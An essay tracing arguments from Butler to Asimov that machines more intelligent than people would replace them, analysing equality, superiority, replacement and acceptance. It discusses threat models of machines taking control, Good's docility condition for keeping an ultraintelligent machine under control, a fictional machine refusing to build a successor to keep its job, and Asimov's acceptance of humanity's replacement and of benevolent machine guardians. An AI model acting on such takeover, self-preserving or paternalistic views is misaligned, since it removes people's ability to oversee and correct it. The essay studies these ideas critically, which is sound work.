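# Whether machines more intelligent than people would replace them: Asimov's question and the fear of supplantation

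## The question and its early forms, 1863 to 1965

The idea that machines might become more intelligent than people and replace them is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described it in a newspaper letter in 1863. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, raised it on British radio in 1951, and the statistician I. J. Good stated it most concisely in 1965. Many later readers encountered it through Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer. In the late 1970s, he asked why engineers who could build a computer as intelligent as a person would have to stop there, and suggested that our replacement might be part of evolution.

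The argument has four steps. The first, equality, is that machines can match human intelligence. The second, superiority, is that they will go on to exceed it. The third, replacement, is that machines which exceed us will take our place. The fourth, acceptance, is that this would be no loss, or would even be right. Writers on the subject often treat evidence for one step as if it proved the next. Equality and superiority concern what machines can do, but replacement also depends on what people, firms and governments do with them. Engineering results could not establish acceptance, because it is a moral claim.

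"Replacement" can mean any of three degrees of loss. Machines may take over people's tasks, as automatic exchanges took over the work of telephone operators. They may take control of events, so that people go on living but no longer decide anything important. Or humanity may die out and machines remain. A society could lose nearly all its jobs and still keep its government. Several early writers expected people to lose control but live in comfort.

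### Chess as a test case

In chess, machines equalled the best human players and then continued to improve, surpassing them within about a decade. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that IBM had built for the purpose, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Nine years later Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik without losing a game. No human player now has a realistic chance against the best programs.

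Computers did not replace human chess players. People still compete for a world championship, and spectators follow it, often with a computer's evaluation of each position on screen. Machines have taken over some tasks, above all the search for good opening moves, which grandmasters now largely leave to software. People still run the tournaments, write the rules and play the games. Audiences pay to watch two people compete, and a machine can't provide that by playing stronger moves.

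This shows that superiority does not by itself bring replacement, but it is a poor guide to how often the two will go together. A hospital that buys a diagnosis wants it to be right and may not care who made it, and an army that loses a battle gains nothing from having had human officers. A chess program also has no use for anything its opponents need, such as land, income or public office. Where customers want the result, or where the loser of a contest loses something real, the case for replacement has to be argued separately.

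### Butler's machines

Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier. Butler asked what would succeed humanity as the dominant creature on earth, and answered that people were building it. He later expanded the idea into three chapters of *Erewhon*, a satirical novel he published anonymously in 1872. Its narrator visits a country whose inhabitants long ago destroyed most of their machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

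The treatise begins by noting that animals and plants change over enormous stretches of time, whereas machines had gone from crude tools to steam engines in a few centuries. It concedes that existing machines have little or no consciousness, but replies that a mollusc does not have much either. If minds once developed from matter that had none, it argues, the lack of consciousness in present machines does not guarantee that later ones will lack it too.

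Butler argued that Darwin's process could apply to machines even though they need people to reproduce them. Red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People also do the selecting. A manufacturer keeps the good designs and scraps the bad ones, much as the stronger leave offspring and the weaker die in nature. He has little choice, because a manufacturer who neglects to improve his machinery will lose his trade to one who does. Machinery as a whole can therefore advance in a direction that no one person chose.

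The argument that machines will replace people rests on people's dependence on them. The treatise claims that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine vanished at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more. In the letter, Butler called for "war to the death" against machines and added that if people found this impossible, that would prove their servitude had already begun.

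Depending on machines does not by itself make people subject to them. People would also starve without wheat, but wheat does not govern them. Dependence becomes subjection only if something can use it to control whoever is dependent, and the engines of 1863 could not control anyone. The observation about competition survives this objection. Competition from other factory owners would stop a factory owner who wanted to give up his machines, and competition from other nations would stop a nation. On this reading, people could lose the power to stop using machines even if the machines never equaled them, had little intelligence, and had no will of their own.

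In the letter, Butler expected people to become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man" rather than go extinct, since machines would still need someone to feed and repair them. He thought people might well be better off under the machines' care than in their wild state. Muehlhauser (2012) lists the letter as an account of an existential risk in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of machine intelligence, which is fair only if the permanent loss of human control counts as one. In *Erewhon*, a second writer replies to the treatise that machines are extra limbs people carry outside their bodies, so a man with better machines is simply a more capable man. The Erewhonians sided with the treatise and, after some bargaining, destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

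It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers read the chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied it and wrote to Darwin that his real target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* of 1736, and its way of reasoning by analogy. He may therefore have written the founding text of the subject partly to show how a clever analogy misleads. Whether the points about selection and competition are correct does not depend on his intent.

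### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in Prague the next year. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers out of a synthetic living substance and sells them as cheap labour. The robots first take over the world's work. Women then stop bearing children, governments arm robots as soldiers, and the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek thus takes his characters through all three degrees of replacement. He does not argue that events would go this way, but the order and the picture of replacement as a revolt both persisted. At the end, two robots fall in love and the last man sends them out as a new Adam and Eve, which leaves open whether the audience should mourn humanity.

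### Whether a machine can outdo its designer

As a satirist and a playwright, Butler and Čapek could take superior machines for granted. By the time working computers existed, there was a standard objection to the idea. In her 1843 commentary on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace had written that such a machine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. If it can do only that, its abilities are limited by its programmer's knowledge, and it cannot be superior.

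In May 1951, three British computer pioneers disagreed about this remark in talks given within ten days of each other on the BBC's Third Programme, according to the surviving transcripts examined in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Douglas Hartree endorsed it. Max Newman, who had started the computer project at Manchester, wanted it "received with some reserve", because a fairly short program could produce a course of calculation that its author could not predict. Turing agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but he rejected what people usually took the remark to imply, arguing that we need not know what the consequences of our orders will be.

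Turing's reply shows that a machine can surprise its programmer, but not that the surprises will be any good. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms), supplied the missing argument in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He answered yes, provided that the designer lets the machine use information from its own experience, so that the environment adds to the design. He worked out the mechanism in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), later reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*.

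Ashby began from the claim that solving a problem means selecting. Any random process will produce ideas, so intelligence lies in rejecting the wrong ones. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if one reads their turns to left and right as a code, spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who scribbles the same equation is not a mathematician, because the child will scribble false ones as readily.

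Selecting one item from N equally likely items takes log₂N bits. Ashby gives the example of a man who needs a plumber, knows of two, and tells his secretary to ring one of them. The man's choice between two plumbers takes one bit. The secretary then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes about 15.6 bits. The man's small selection led to the secretary's much larger selection of the same plumber. A designer can do the same by choosing a device that does the selecting, just as a gardener who chooses a sieve does not have to pick out the stones by hand.

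To make this automatic, Ashby joined the system that needed changing to a tester, which comes to rest only when a chosen condition holds. Until then, the tester keeps making random changes to the first system. Only an arrangement that satisfies the condition can last, so the pair will sooner or later settle on a solution that the designer never thought of. Ashby had built a small example, the Homeostat, from four electrical units with a needle on each. A bystander could set the connections in any way, and the machine would run through settings drawn from a table of random numbers, some 300,000 combinations in all, until the needles returned to the centre.

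Ashby spent half of the paper on the problem of how long the method would take. If a problem has a thousand parts and each can take a hundred values, trying every combination means 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which no conceivable machine could finish. If the parts can be settled one at a time, the number falls to 100,000, and at one trial a second the search takes little more than a day. The method's practicality therefore depends on how far real problems can be split into parts that can be settled separately. Ashby admitted that nobody had properly explored this for the social and economic problems that interested him most. He also warned that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a piece by one square can abruptly change the value of a position, while most natural systems change more smoothly.

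Ashby won the point of principle against Lovelace's dictum, but that point concerns only whether machines can surpass people, not whether they would replace them. In his scheme, a person's only remaining role is to state the conditions that the machine must meet. His example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine adjusts the economy until all three conditions hold, but a great many societies would satisfy them, including some that nobody would want to live in. He treated the machine as a tool and did not ask who would be in charge once it was running.

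### Turing on machines taking control

Turing did ask the question, in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk broadcast on 15 May 1951 as part of a series on the Third Programme, whose talks drew perhaps 90,000 listeners. Most of the talk argues that a computer could equal the brain. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results. If the brain is a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing granted that this inference also requires the brain's behaviour to be predictable, in principle, by calculation. He did not claim to know how to write the program, but he believed the process would resemble teaching.

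Turing then briefly discussed what would follow, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* A machine that can think might think more intelligently than we do, Turing said, and even if we kept such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, which worries nobody because it would take millions of years, whereas machines might take less than a thousand. In this talk he was troubled by a loss of human standing, and he allowed that people might still be able to turn the machines off.

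Turing went further in another talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio on which a panel questioned the week's guest. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably not take long to outstrip our feeble powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

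The "therefore" in that sentence needs more support than Turing gave it. Long life and good conversation are reasons to expect machines to grow cleverer, but they do not explain why cleverer machines would end up in command. The only support he offered for that step was the reference to Butler, whose reasoning was about dependence and competition and hardly at all about cleverness. Turing also did not explain why people could no longer turn off the power.

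Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, offered one reason to doubt that people could rely on the switch. Wiener (1960) wrote that people can in theory criticise what their machines do, but the criticism may come long after it could have made a difference, because machines act so much faster than people understand. He compared this to a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts to seeing it. People can switch a machine off at a strategic moment only if they recognise that moment. This is a better argument for a loss of control than anything in Turing's two talks, because it requires machines only to be faster than people, not more intelligent.

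### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good worked under Turing as a statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, where the two talked about chess-playing machines. In a 1959 report for IBM, he wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and that the end might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. His best-known version of the argument takes up a few sentences near the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about how a brain might store meaning.

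Good opened by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did not defend the claim, and his next sentence turned to how to design one. The date helps explain the tone. According to a note by Good, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he had given from October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reads the sentence in that light in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book. He says Good thought that war, pollution and the arms race had become more than human thinking could handle, and that only better thinking would save us.

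An ultraintelligent machine is defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a high standard because it requires superiority in every kind of intellectual work, and the argument therefore skips machines that merely equal people. The standard is lower than it looks in one respect, because it compares the machine with any single person, and no single person designs a computer. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still be less capable than a whole industry of engineers.

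Good argued from this definition that the machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and the machine surpasses people at all such activities. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. That successor would be a better designer again, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid growth in machine intelligence, and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

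The first step in this loop is hard to dispute, but an explosion does not follow from it, because the premises don't specify the size of each improvement. Suppose that the first redesign adds ten units of ability, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine is then better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches twenty units. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast and that the generations not take longer and longer to design, build and test. Whether technology meets these conditions is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle. Researchers began to examine the loop in detail only decades later.

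Good was aware of the gap. He had written more cautiously in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he said there might be a "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines. Machines limited in this way would still be enormously useful for searching records and translating languages, but they would work without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note, he also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would run into problems of organisation, as large companies and countries do. He had already used the word "unquestionably" in the 1962 essay, two pages before he discussed the ceiling.

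The same essay contains his best reason for thinking that equality would lead to superiority. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and humans have existed for only about the last million of them. On this view, the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to an ordinary human baby would cost many times as much, but getting from there to the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. The difference between an average person and a genius looks large to us but is small compared with everything that had to come first, so a builder who can reach the average has no reason to expect a barrier just above it.

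Good used this thought in 1965 against B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer. Bowden had seen no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have a simpler way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if somebody could build one, a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. That figure is a guess, and it goes further than the comparison with Newton supports, because a second Newton would not far surpass the cleverest people. But the general argument is sound, and it anticipates Asimov's question by more than a decade.

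Good also considered a machine that might not cooperate, citing a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself instead, by adding equipment. An intelligence explosion could then still happen, but Good did not pursue what it would mean for people to live with a machine that guards its own position.

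The argument ends with its most quoted sentence. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the "last invention" that people ever had to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people usually leave out the condition, and organism.earth's online collection, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, omits it. The condition makes Good's conclusion much less cheerful. He was relying on the machine to explain how to control it, but people could trust that explanation only if the machine were already docile. In 1959 he had said that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how to do this then or in 1965.

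Good was frank and mostly pleased about machines taking over people's tasks. In the 1962 essay he expected human scientists to play a secondary role, and he expected cheap robots to cause unemployment, for which the machines would propose remedies. He wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was forecasting more cautiously that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century, but neither forecast came true.

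### The report that Good changed his mind

Several writers report that Good later reversed his opening sentence. The evidence is a biographical note, written in the third person, which he submitted in 1998 when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, but which nobody read out at the ceremony. After Good's death, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for some thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion and gave him a copy of the note. In it Good recalls the sentence about survival as his words during the Cold War and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks international competition will prevent us from stopping the machines from taking over, and writes of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." The New Statesman (2023) quotes the same words.

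Barrat's report seems sound. The quotation is specific, Barrat explains how he obtained it, and the person who gave it to him knew Good well. But it rests on one short, playful document that Good never published, in which he wrote only that he "suspects" the darker outcome. He had already named extermination as a possibility in 1959. Good does not withdraw the design loop in the quoted lines, but because of what he expected nations to do, he gave up hope that people would keep control.

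### What each author argued and what he assumed

| Author | Equality | Superiority | Replacement | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Argued, from the growth of minds out of mindless matter | Argued, from the speed at which machines improve | Control: argued, from dependence and competition | Entertained in the letter, which ends with a call to destroy machines |
| Čapek | Assumed | Assumed | All three degrees: shown on stage, not argued | Left open |
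| Turing | Argued, from the universality of computers | Argued in two sentences | Control: asserted, with a reference to Butler | Not claimed |
| Ashby | Not needed | Argued, from the amplification of selection | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Good | Assumed | Argued, from the design loop and the small cost of going past the human level | Tasks: expected. Control: avoided in 1965 by assuming docility, expected in 1998 | Welcomed for tasks only |

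Most of the careful work in this period was on whether machines could become more intelligent than people, and by 1965 there was already a good case that nothing special would stop them at the human level. Only Butler gave a real argument that people would lose control, and he barely mentioned intelligence in it. In his view, people keep improving their machines because others are improving theirs, and anyone who stopped would lose out. Good followed a different line of reasoning in the 1960s, and when he later changed his mind about where it led, he gave the same reason as Butler.

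## Asimov's question and his two answers, 1977 to 1990

Good had left open how people would keep an ultraintelligent machine docile. Isaac Asimov thought engineers could manage that. By the late 1970s he had spent almost forty years writing stories in which most robots served people faithfully, and he asked whether machines that never injured anyone might still take humanity's place. In 1977 he suggested that more intelligent computers might well succeed us, and that this might not be a bad thing. In 1979 he argued instead that computers and brains have different kinds of intelligence.

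Asimov gave his first answer in a short essay, "Our Intelligent Tools", and his second in "Intelligences Together". "The Machine and the Robot" (1978) is about what people fear in machines, and "The Laws of Robotics" (1979) is about whether intelligent machines would look after us. All four essays are in his collection *Robot Visions* (1990; in Spanish, *Visiones De Robot*). The book is mostly fiction, with eighteen robot stories followed by brief essays, according to a review in Publishers Weekly (1990).

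### Robots with safeguards

As a boy, Asimov read magazine stories in which one robot after another turned on its maker. He named the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex, after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a scientist brings a creature to life and abandons it in terror, and it kills people he loves in revenge. Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which Asimov thought a dreadful play, applied the same plot to the whole human species. Asimov had grown tired of the plot's moral, that there are things humanity was not meant to know. He replied that every useful discovery does damage. Fire cooks food but also burns down houses, and the compass improved navigation but also led to the destruction of civilisations in Mexico and Peru, yet nobody proposes to give up all knowledge because of this.

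In 1939, at nineteen, Asimov wrote "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid that cannot help being loyal because its makers built it that way. He spelled out the principle as the Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", published in March 1942. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by failing to act. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*, a review by Joelle Renstrom, quotes him as later saying he had convinced himself that the laws were "both necessary and sufficient for human safety". He did not expect them to cure the Frankenstein complex, because he thought people might know about the laws and still feel "an ineradicable fear and distrust".

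Asimov thought about robots as an engineer thinks about power saws. A safety device may be faulty or inadequate, but its makers learn from the failure and improve the next model. This is a sensible answer to the fear of injury, but it assumes that people survive the failure and can still order the next model, which would not be true if the machines had replaced them. The fear of being replaced therefore needs a separate answer, and the Three Laws address only the fear of injury.

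### A computer the size of an asteroid

"Our Intelligent Tools" begins with an argument about size. A robot's computer has to fit inside its head, but Asimov saw no reason for a stationary computer to be small. He compared how fast signals cross a large brain and a large computer.

The fastest nerve impulses travel at about 100 metres a second. If the path from one end of a human brain to the other is 20 centimetres, a signal crosses it in 0.002 seconds. In a brain 15 kilometres long, the trip would take 150 seconds, and the delay would cancel any gain from the extra size. Electrical signals travel at close to 300,000 kilometres a second, three million times as fast. A computer could therefore be three million times as long as the brain, or 600 kilometres, and a signal would still cross it in 0.002 seconds. Asimov concluded that a computer as big as an asteroid could process information as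 quickly as a brain does.

The arithmetic is right, although signals in real cables travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the width to about 400 kilometres. But the calculation considers only delay, and heat is a harder limit on a large machine. A human brain gives off about 20 watts from a volume of about 1.3 litres. A sphere 600 kilometres across has room for nearly 10²⁰ brains, and at the same power per litre it would produce about 1.7 × 10²¹ watts. All of that heat has to leave through the surface, and because a sphere's volume grows faster than its surface, a larger sphere has to shed more heat through each square metre. This one would have to shed about 1.5 billion watts per square metre, more than twenty times what the surface of the Sun emits. Asimov's asteroid would vaporise unless its builders packed its parts far less densely than a brain's.

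Delay also doesn't measure how much information gets through. The number of components in a machine grows with its volume, but the number of wires that can pass through its middle grows only with the area of a cross-section. In a computer three million times as long as a brain and just as densely packed, each component's share of that traffic would be a three-millionth of what it is in a brain. A delay of a five-hundredth of a second matters little in a brain, because one nerve impulse lasts about that long. A modern processor goes through several million steps in the same time, and would be idle for most of them if it had to wait for a signal from the far side.

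Asimov's argument holds for a much smaller machine. A computer 20 metres long, the size of a building, is a hundred times as long as a brain, but signals can cross it about thirty thousand times faster than they cross a brain. Its owners can also cool it. The argument therefore removes one reason for thinking that machines would have to stop at the human level. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says he has never seen such a point discussed, even in science fiction. Asimov had discussed one version of it, in an essay rather than a story.

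Asimov then asked whether there was any theoretical limit to how intelligent a computer could become, and said he had never heard of one. The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed one in 1962, when he conjectured that no system, living or artificial, could process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. That limit is so far above anything a brain does that it would not stop computers from surpassing people. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argue that present-day semiconductors use too much power for anyone to build a superintelligence from them. Such a machine would have to outdo a large population of people while running on hardware that is orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain. If they are right, the limit applies to one kind of hardware and not to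 intelligence in general, since the brain runs on 20 watts.

The weakest part of the essay is Asimov's claim that a computer can do more whenever engineers fit more complexity into a given volume or build a larger machine of the same density. A bigger computer can store and calculate more, but somebody still has to work out how to organise it. Similarly, sperm whales have brains about five times as heavy as ours but lack our ability to engineer things.

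### Genius, atoms and genes

Asimov expected readers to object that no computer could compose a great symphony or devise a great scientific theory. He wrote that he was usually tempted to ask such people whether they could do it themselves. The retort is fair up to a point, because a standard of human intelligence set at Beethoven's level excludes nearly everyone.

To account for genius, he argued that the brain contains only atoms and molecules, and that some people are geniuses only because theirs are arranged in a particular complex order. If people can arrange atoms in a suitably complex order in a computer, it could produce works of genius too. Its parts may be coarser than the brain's, but its builders can compensate by making it larger.

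This is an argument from existence. Brains are physical objects, brains think, and so physical objects can think. People who believe the mind is more than the brain will reject the first step. For those who accept it, the argument gives good reason to believe that machines could equal human intelligence, but it doesn't indicate when, since knowing that an arrangement exists does not help much in finding it. The argument is weaker for machines surpassing people, because there are plenty of working examples of human intelligence and none of anything far above it.

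Asimov took up the objection that computers do only what their programmers tell them, which Turing and Ashby had answered in the 1950s. He replied that brains do only what their genes have programmed them to do. That programming includes the ability to learn, and a computer's programming would include it too. The comparison depends only on this point about learning, so it holds although genes do not specify what a brain will do in the way a program specifies a calculation. A child learns French using abilities that come from its genes, even though its genes contain no knowledge of French.

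### The question and what the popular quotation leaves out

If a computer can be as intelligent as a human being, Asimov then asked, "why can't it be made more intelligent as well ..." Renstrom quotes the question with these ellipses, and many people now encounter it in this form.

The essay's argument has more steps than it does in this form, where he seems to treat the power of computers as reason enough for the end of humanity. He wrote that the random development of atoms and molecules had taken some three billion years to produce a species intelligent enough to take the next step in centuries or even decades, after which things would move very fast. He asked whether computers more intelligent than people would then replace us, and saw no reason why they should not. He thought they might be as kind as they were intelligent and let humanity dwindle by attrition, with people dying in the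 ordinary way and fewer and fewer being born. They might keep a few of us as pets or on reservations.

Asimov waited until this point to say that it might be time for us to go. He based this on human conduct, asking readers to consider what humanity was doing to itself. He wrote that perhaps the real danger was that computers would not develop far enough, soon enough, to take over. This reverses the usual worry that they will replace us.

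Asimov had been more definite the year before. On 20 October 1976 he answered questions at a college in Brockport, New York, in a session that Ingersoll (1987) edited as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*. When machines became intelligent enough to replace us, he said, "I think they should." He argued that one species had often replaced another because it was in some way more efficient, and he did not think *Homo sapiens* had "any divine right to the top rung". He thought people were doing such a miserable job of preserving the Earth and its life that the sooner something replaced them, the better for all other forms of life. When Jack Wolf, one of the questioners, suggested that we might not leave much that anything except robots could live in, Asimov replied, "Give us 30 years, and the replacement will come too late."

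Asimov gave two arguments for accepting replacement. The argument from natural history is weak, because a record of species replacing one another shows only that replacement happens. Efficiency doesn't justify replacement either, since a species can eat and breed efficiently and still ruin the place it moves into. The argument from conduct is better, because it rests on a standard, the preservation of the Earth's living things, by which humanity may really be doing badly. But it supports a handover only if the successor would do better by that standard, and Asimov offered no reason to think that a computer would care about forests. He seems to have expected intelligence to bring kindness, though his own complaint about an intelligent species wrecking its planet is evidence against this.

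His thirty-year deadline, counted from 1976, has also passed. By 2006 no machine was in a position to replace people as the dominant form of life. People had done a great deal of damage to the living world in those thirty years, but much of it could still be saved.

The popular quotation also omits a note that Asimov attached to the end of the essay in *Robot Visions*. In it, he said he presented this view only as something to think about, and that he took a completely different one in "Intelligences Together", later in the same collection. He can't have written the note for the original readers of 1977, because "Intelligences Together" did not exist until 1979. The note is hard to reconcile with the 1976 conversation, in which he gave the same view as his own opinion. The most likely explanation is that he held the view with some conviction in 1976 and 1977 and with less by the time he wrote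 the note.

Asimov said that he might give different answers to the same question at different times in his life. Wolf had reminded him of a 1938 debate on whether the Earth should surrender to a superior invading civilisation, in which he had argued for fighting on. Asimov replied that in the year of the Munich agreement nobody could think of surrender without thinking of the Nazis, and that as a Jew he would have been better off dead. Once nuclear war might destroy everyone, he no longer thought it right to kill the whole species to avoid submission, because a defeated people might win in some later generation, whereas "for the entire human race to be dead is final". This remark is a serious objection to his own case for replacement. Machines that let humanity dwindle to nothing would end it just as finally as bombs, and he could accept replacement by machines only because he expected something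 better to be left afterwards.

### The fear of supplantation

In "The Machine and the Robot", Asimov asked what people fear about machines. He began with a sharpened stone, which is almost part of the hand that holds it, whereas a spear leaves its owner's control as soon as he throws it. He argued that technology has continued in that direction because a machine is more valuable the less attention it needs. The same trend makes machines more frightening, and people can feel that fear in advance by imagining a machine that needs no control at all. The Greeks already imagined one in Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete.

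The simplest fear is that a machine out of control will hurt somebody. Asimov thought this too shallow to explain the myths. People have hardly ever given up an important technology because of the injuries it caused. Instead they have added more technology, such as chimneys for smoky fires and shields against spears. Cars killed fifty thousand Americans a year, yet he expected even people protesting against machines to arrive by car. The first exception he saw was the atomic bomb of 1945, which many people wanted to abandon because no benefit could outweigh the harm it might do. Campaigns followed against other technologies, including biological weapons, supersonic airliners and breeder reactors. He wrote that none of these had yet been given up, which was too strong even in 1978, because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and Congress had stopped funding an American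 supersonic airliner in 1971.

Asimov then turned from physical harm to mental harm. A machine might leave people safe and comfortable but still destroy something essential in them. People worry that television will leave nobody able to read, or that pocket calculators will leave nobody able to add. A Spartan king is supposed to have mourned the end of human valour after watching a catapult at work. Asimov thought this fear was old and real, but not the deepest one.

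Asimov thought this fear rested on a deeper one, the fear of irreversible change. People find cycles comforting because night gives way to day and winter to summer, so nothing is lost for good. They even look for cycles where there are none. Asimov's example was cosmology, where he thought the evidence favoured a universe that expands for ever, though people would rather believe in one that collapses and starts again. The irreversible change that matters most to us is death. Children who once depended on their parents grow up, take their places and outlive them, so people face death knowing that somebody else will have what was theirs.

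Asimov found this fear in the Greek story of Cronos, who had overthrown his own father and swallowed his children so that none could do the same to him. One of them, Zeus, escaped and took his throne. Asimov thought an intelligent machine would be to humanity what Zeus was to Cronos. The great fear, he wrote, is "not that machinery will harm us—but that it will supplant us" and make us obsolete. He thought stories about intelligent machines have only one basic plot, in which people create a machine to serve them and it ends up dominating them. He called the fear behind this plot the "fear of supplantation". He thought it had risen again after the First World War, with *R.U.R.*, and that optimism had mostly prevailed over it in the science-fiction magazines between 1926 and 1959.

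Separating the fear of being supplanted from the fear of injury was a real advance. A perfectly safe machine would satisfy someone who fears injury, but not someone who fears that people will no longer matter. It might even make things worse, since people hand over more of their affairs to machines they trust. Butler had forecast that machines would look after people as people look after dogs, and Asimov used the same idea to explain what upsets us.

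Asimov's ranking of the two fears is much less well supported than his distinction between them. His evidence consists of myths and stories, and storytellers choose plots that hold an audience. A father and son fighting for a throne make a better story than a faulty boiler, regardless of which kind of danger kills more people. Asimov dismissed the fear of injury because it had so rarely led anyone to give up a technology, but the fear of supplantation had not done so any more often. He saw a large part of the public demand that a technology be abandoned only in the case of the atomic bomb, and people wanted to be rid of it because it might kill them all.

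Asimov ended more gently, suggesting that if machines do succeed us, they may rule better than we have, as Zeus might be a better ruler than Cronos. The myth supports this less than he needed. The Greek poet Hesiod wrote that the golden race of mortals lived without toil or grief when Cronos was king, and that people had to work for a living under Zeus.

The comparison with children is more persuasive, because most parents do not resent that their children will outlive them, and many would be heartbroken to outlive their children. But parents would die whether or not they had children, and something of theirs goes on through their children. Under replacement by attrition, people would still die but would no longer leave children behind. Whether machines could take the children's place depends on how much of what people value the machines would carry forward, which their intelligence does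 not determine.

### Leisure and guardians

Asimov welcomed the first degree of replacement, in which machines take over people's tasks. In "Whatever You Wish", another 1977 essay, he imagined a world in which a small number of people supervised the machines because they enjoyed it, while the rest collected stamps, made pots, cooked or acted in plays. He compared them to the aristocrats of the past, who lived off slaves and peasants and used their leisure for literature and philosophy, except that the slaves would now be machines. He thought some people might choose to do nothing, but that few would keep it up because it is so hard. In "Future Fantastic" (1989), he was convinced that a third of the population would spend the twenty-first century entertaining the other two-thirds.

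The comparison with aristocrats omits that they owned the land and commanded the soldiers, so the peasants had to feed them. People who had no work and did not own the machines would depend on the machines' owners, and Asimov did not ask who those owners would be.

In "The Laws of Robotics" Asimov considered the second degree, the loss of control. He began with the worry that computers might get rid of us as we got rid of spears and tinderboxes. He answered that designers would build in the Three Laws, because people have always applied the same laws to tools. A tool must be safe to use, do its job as long as it does so safely, and stay intact unless safety or the job requires its destruction. He conceded that safeguards fail, since cars still kill people and thieves still rob banks. But he suggested that computers intelligent enough to replace us might not need the laws, because they might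 look after us out of benevolence.

Some readers would object that people are not children, and that such protection would destroy what makes us human. Asimov told them to look at the world, past and present, and ask whether we are not destructive children who need protecting for our own sake. He added that if we want others to treat us as adults, we might start by behaving like adults. This witty reply treats humanity as one person who has misbehaved. Most people have never started a war, but a guardian that took decisions away from everyone would take them away from those people too.

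The First Law forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing. No tool has that duty, so Asimov was wrong to claim that the laws of tools and the laws of robots match exactly. A machine that has this duty, and is intelligent enough to foresee harm on a large scale, has a reason to intervene in nearly everything.

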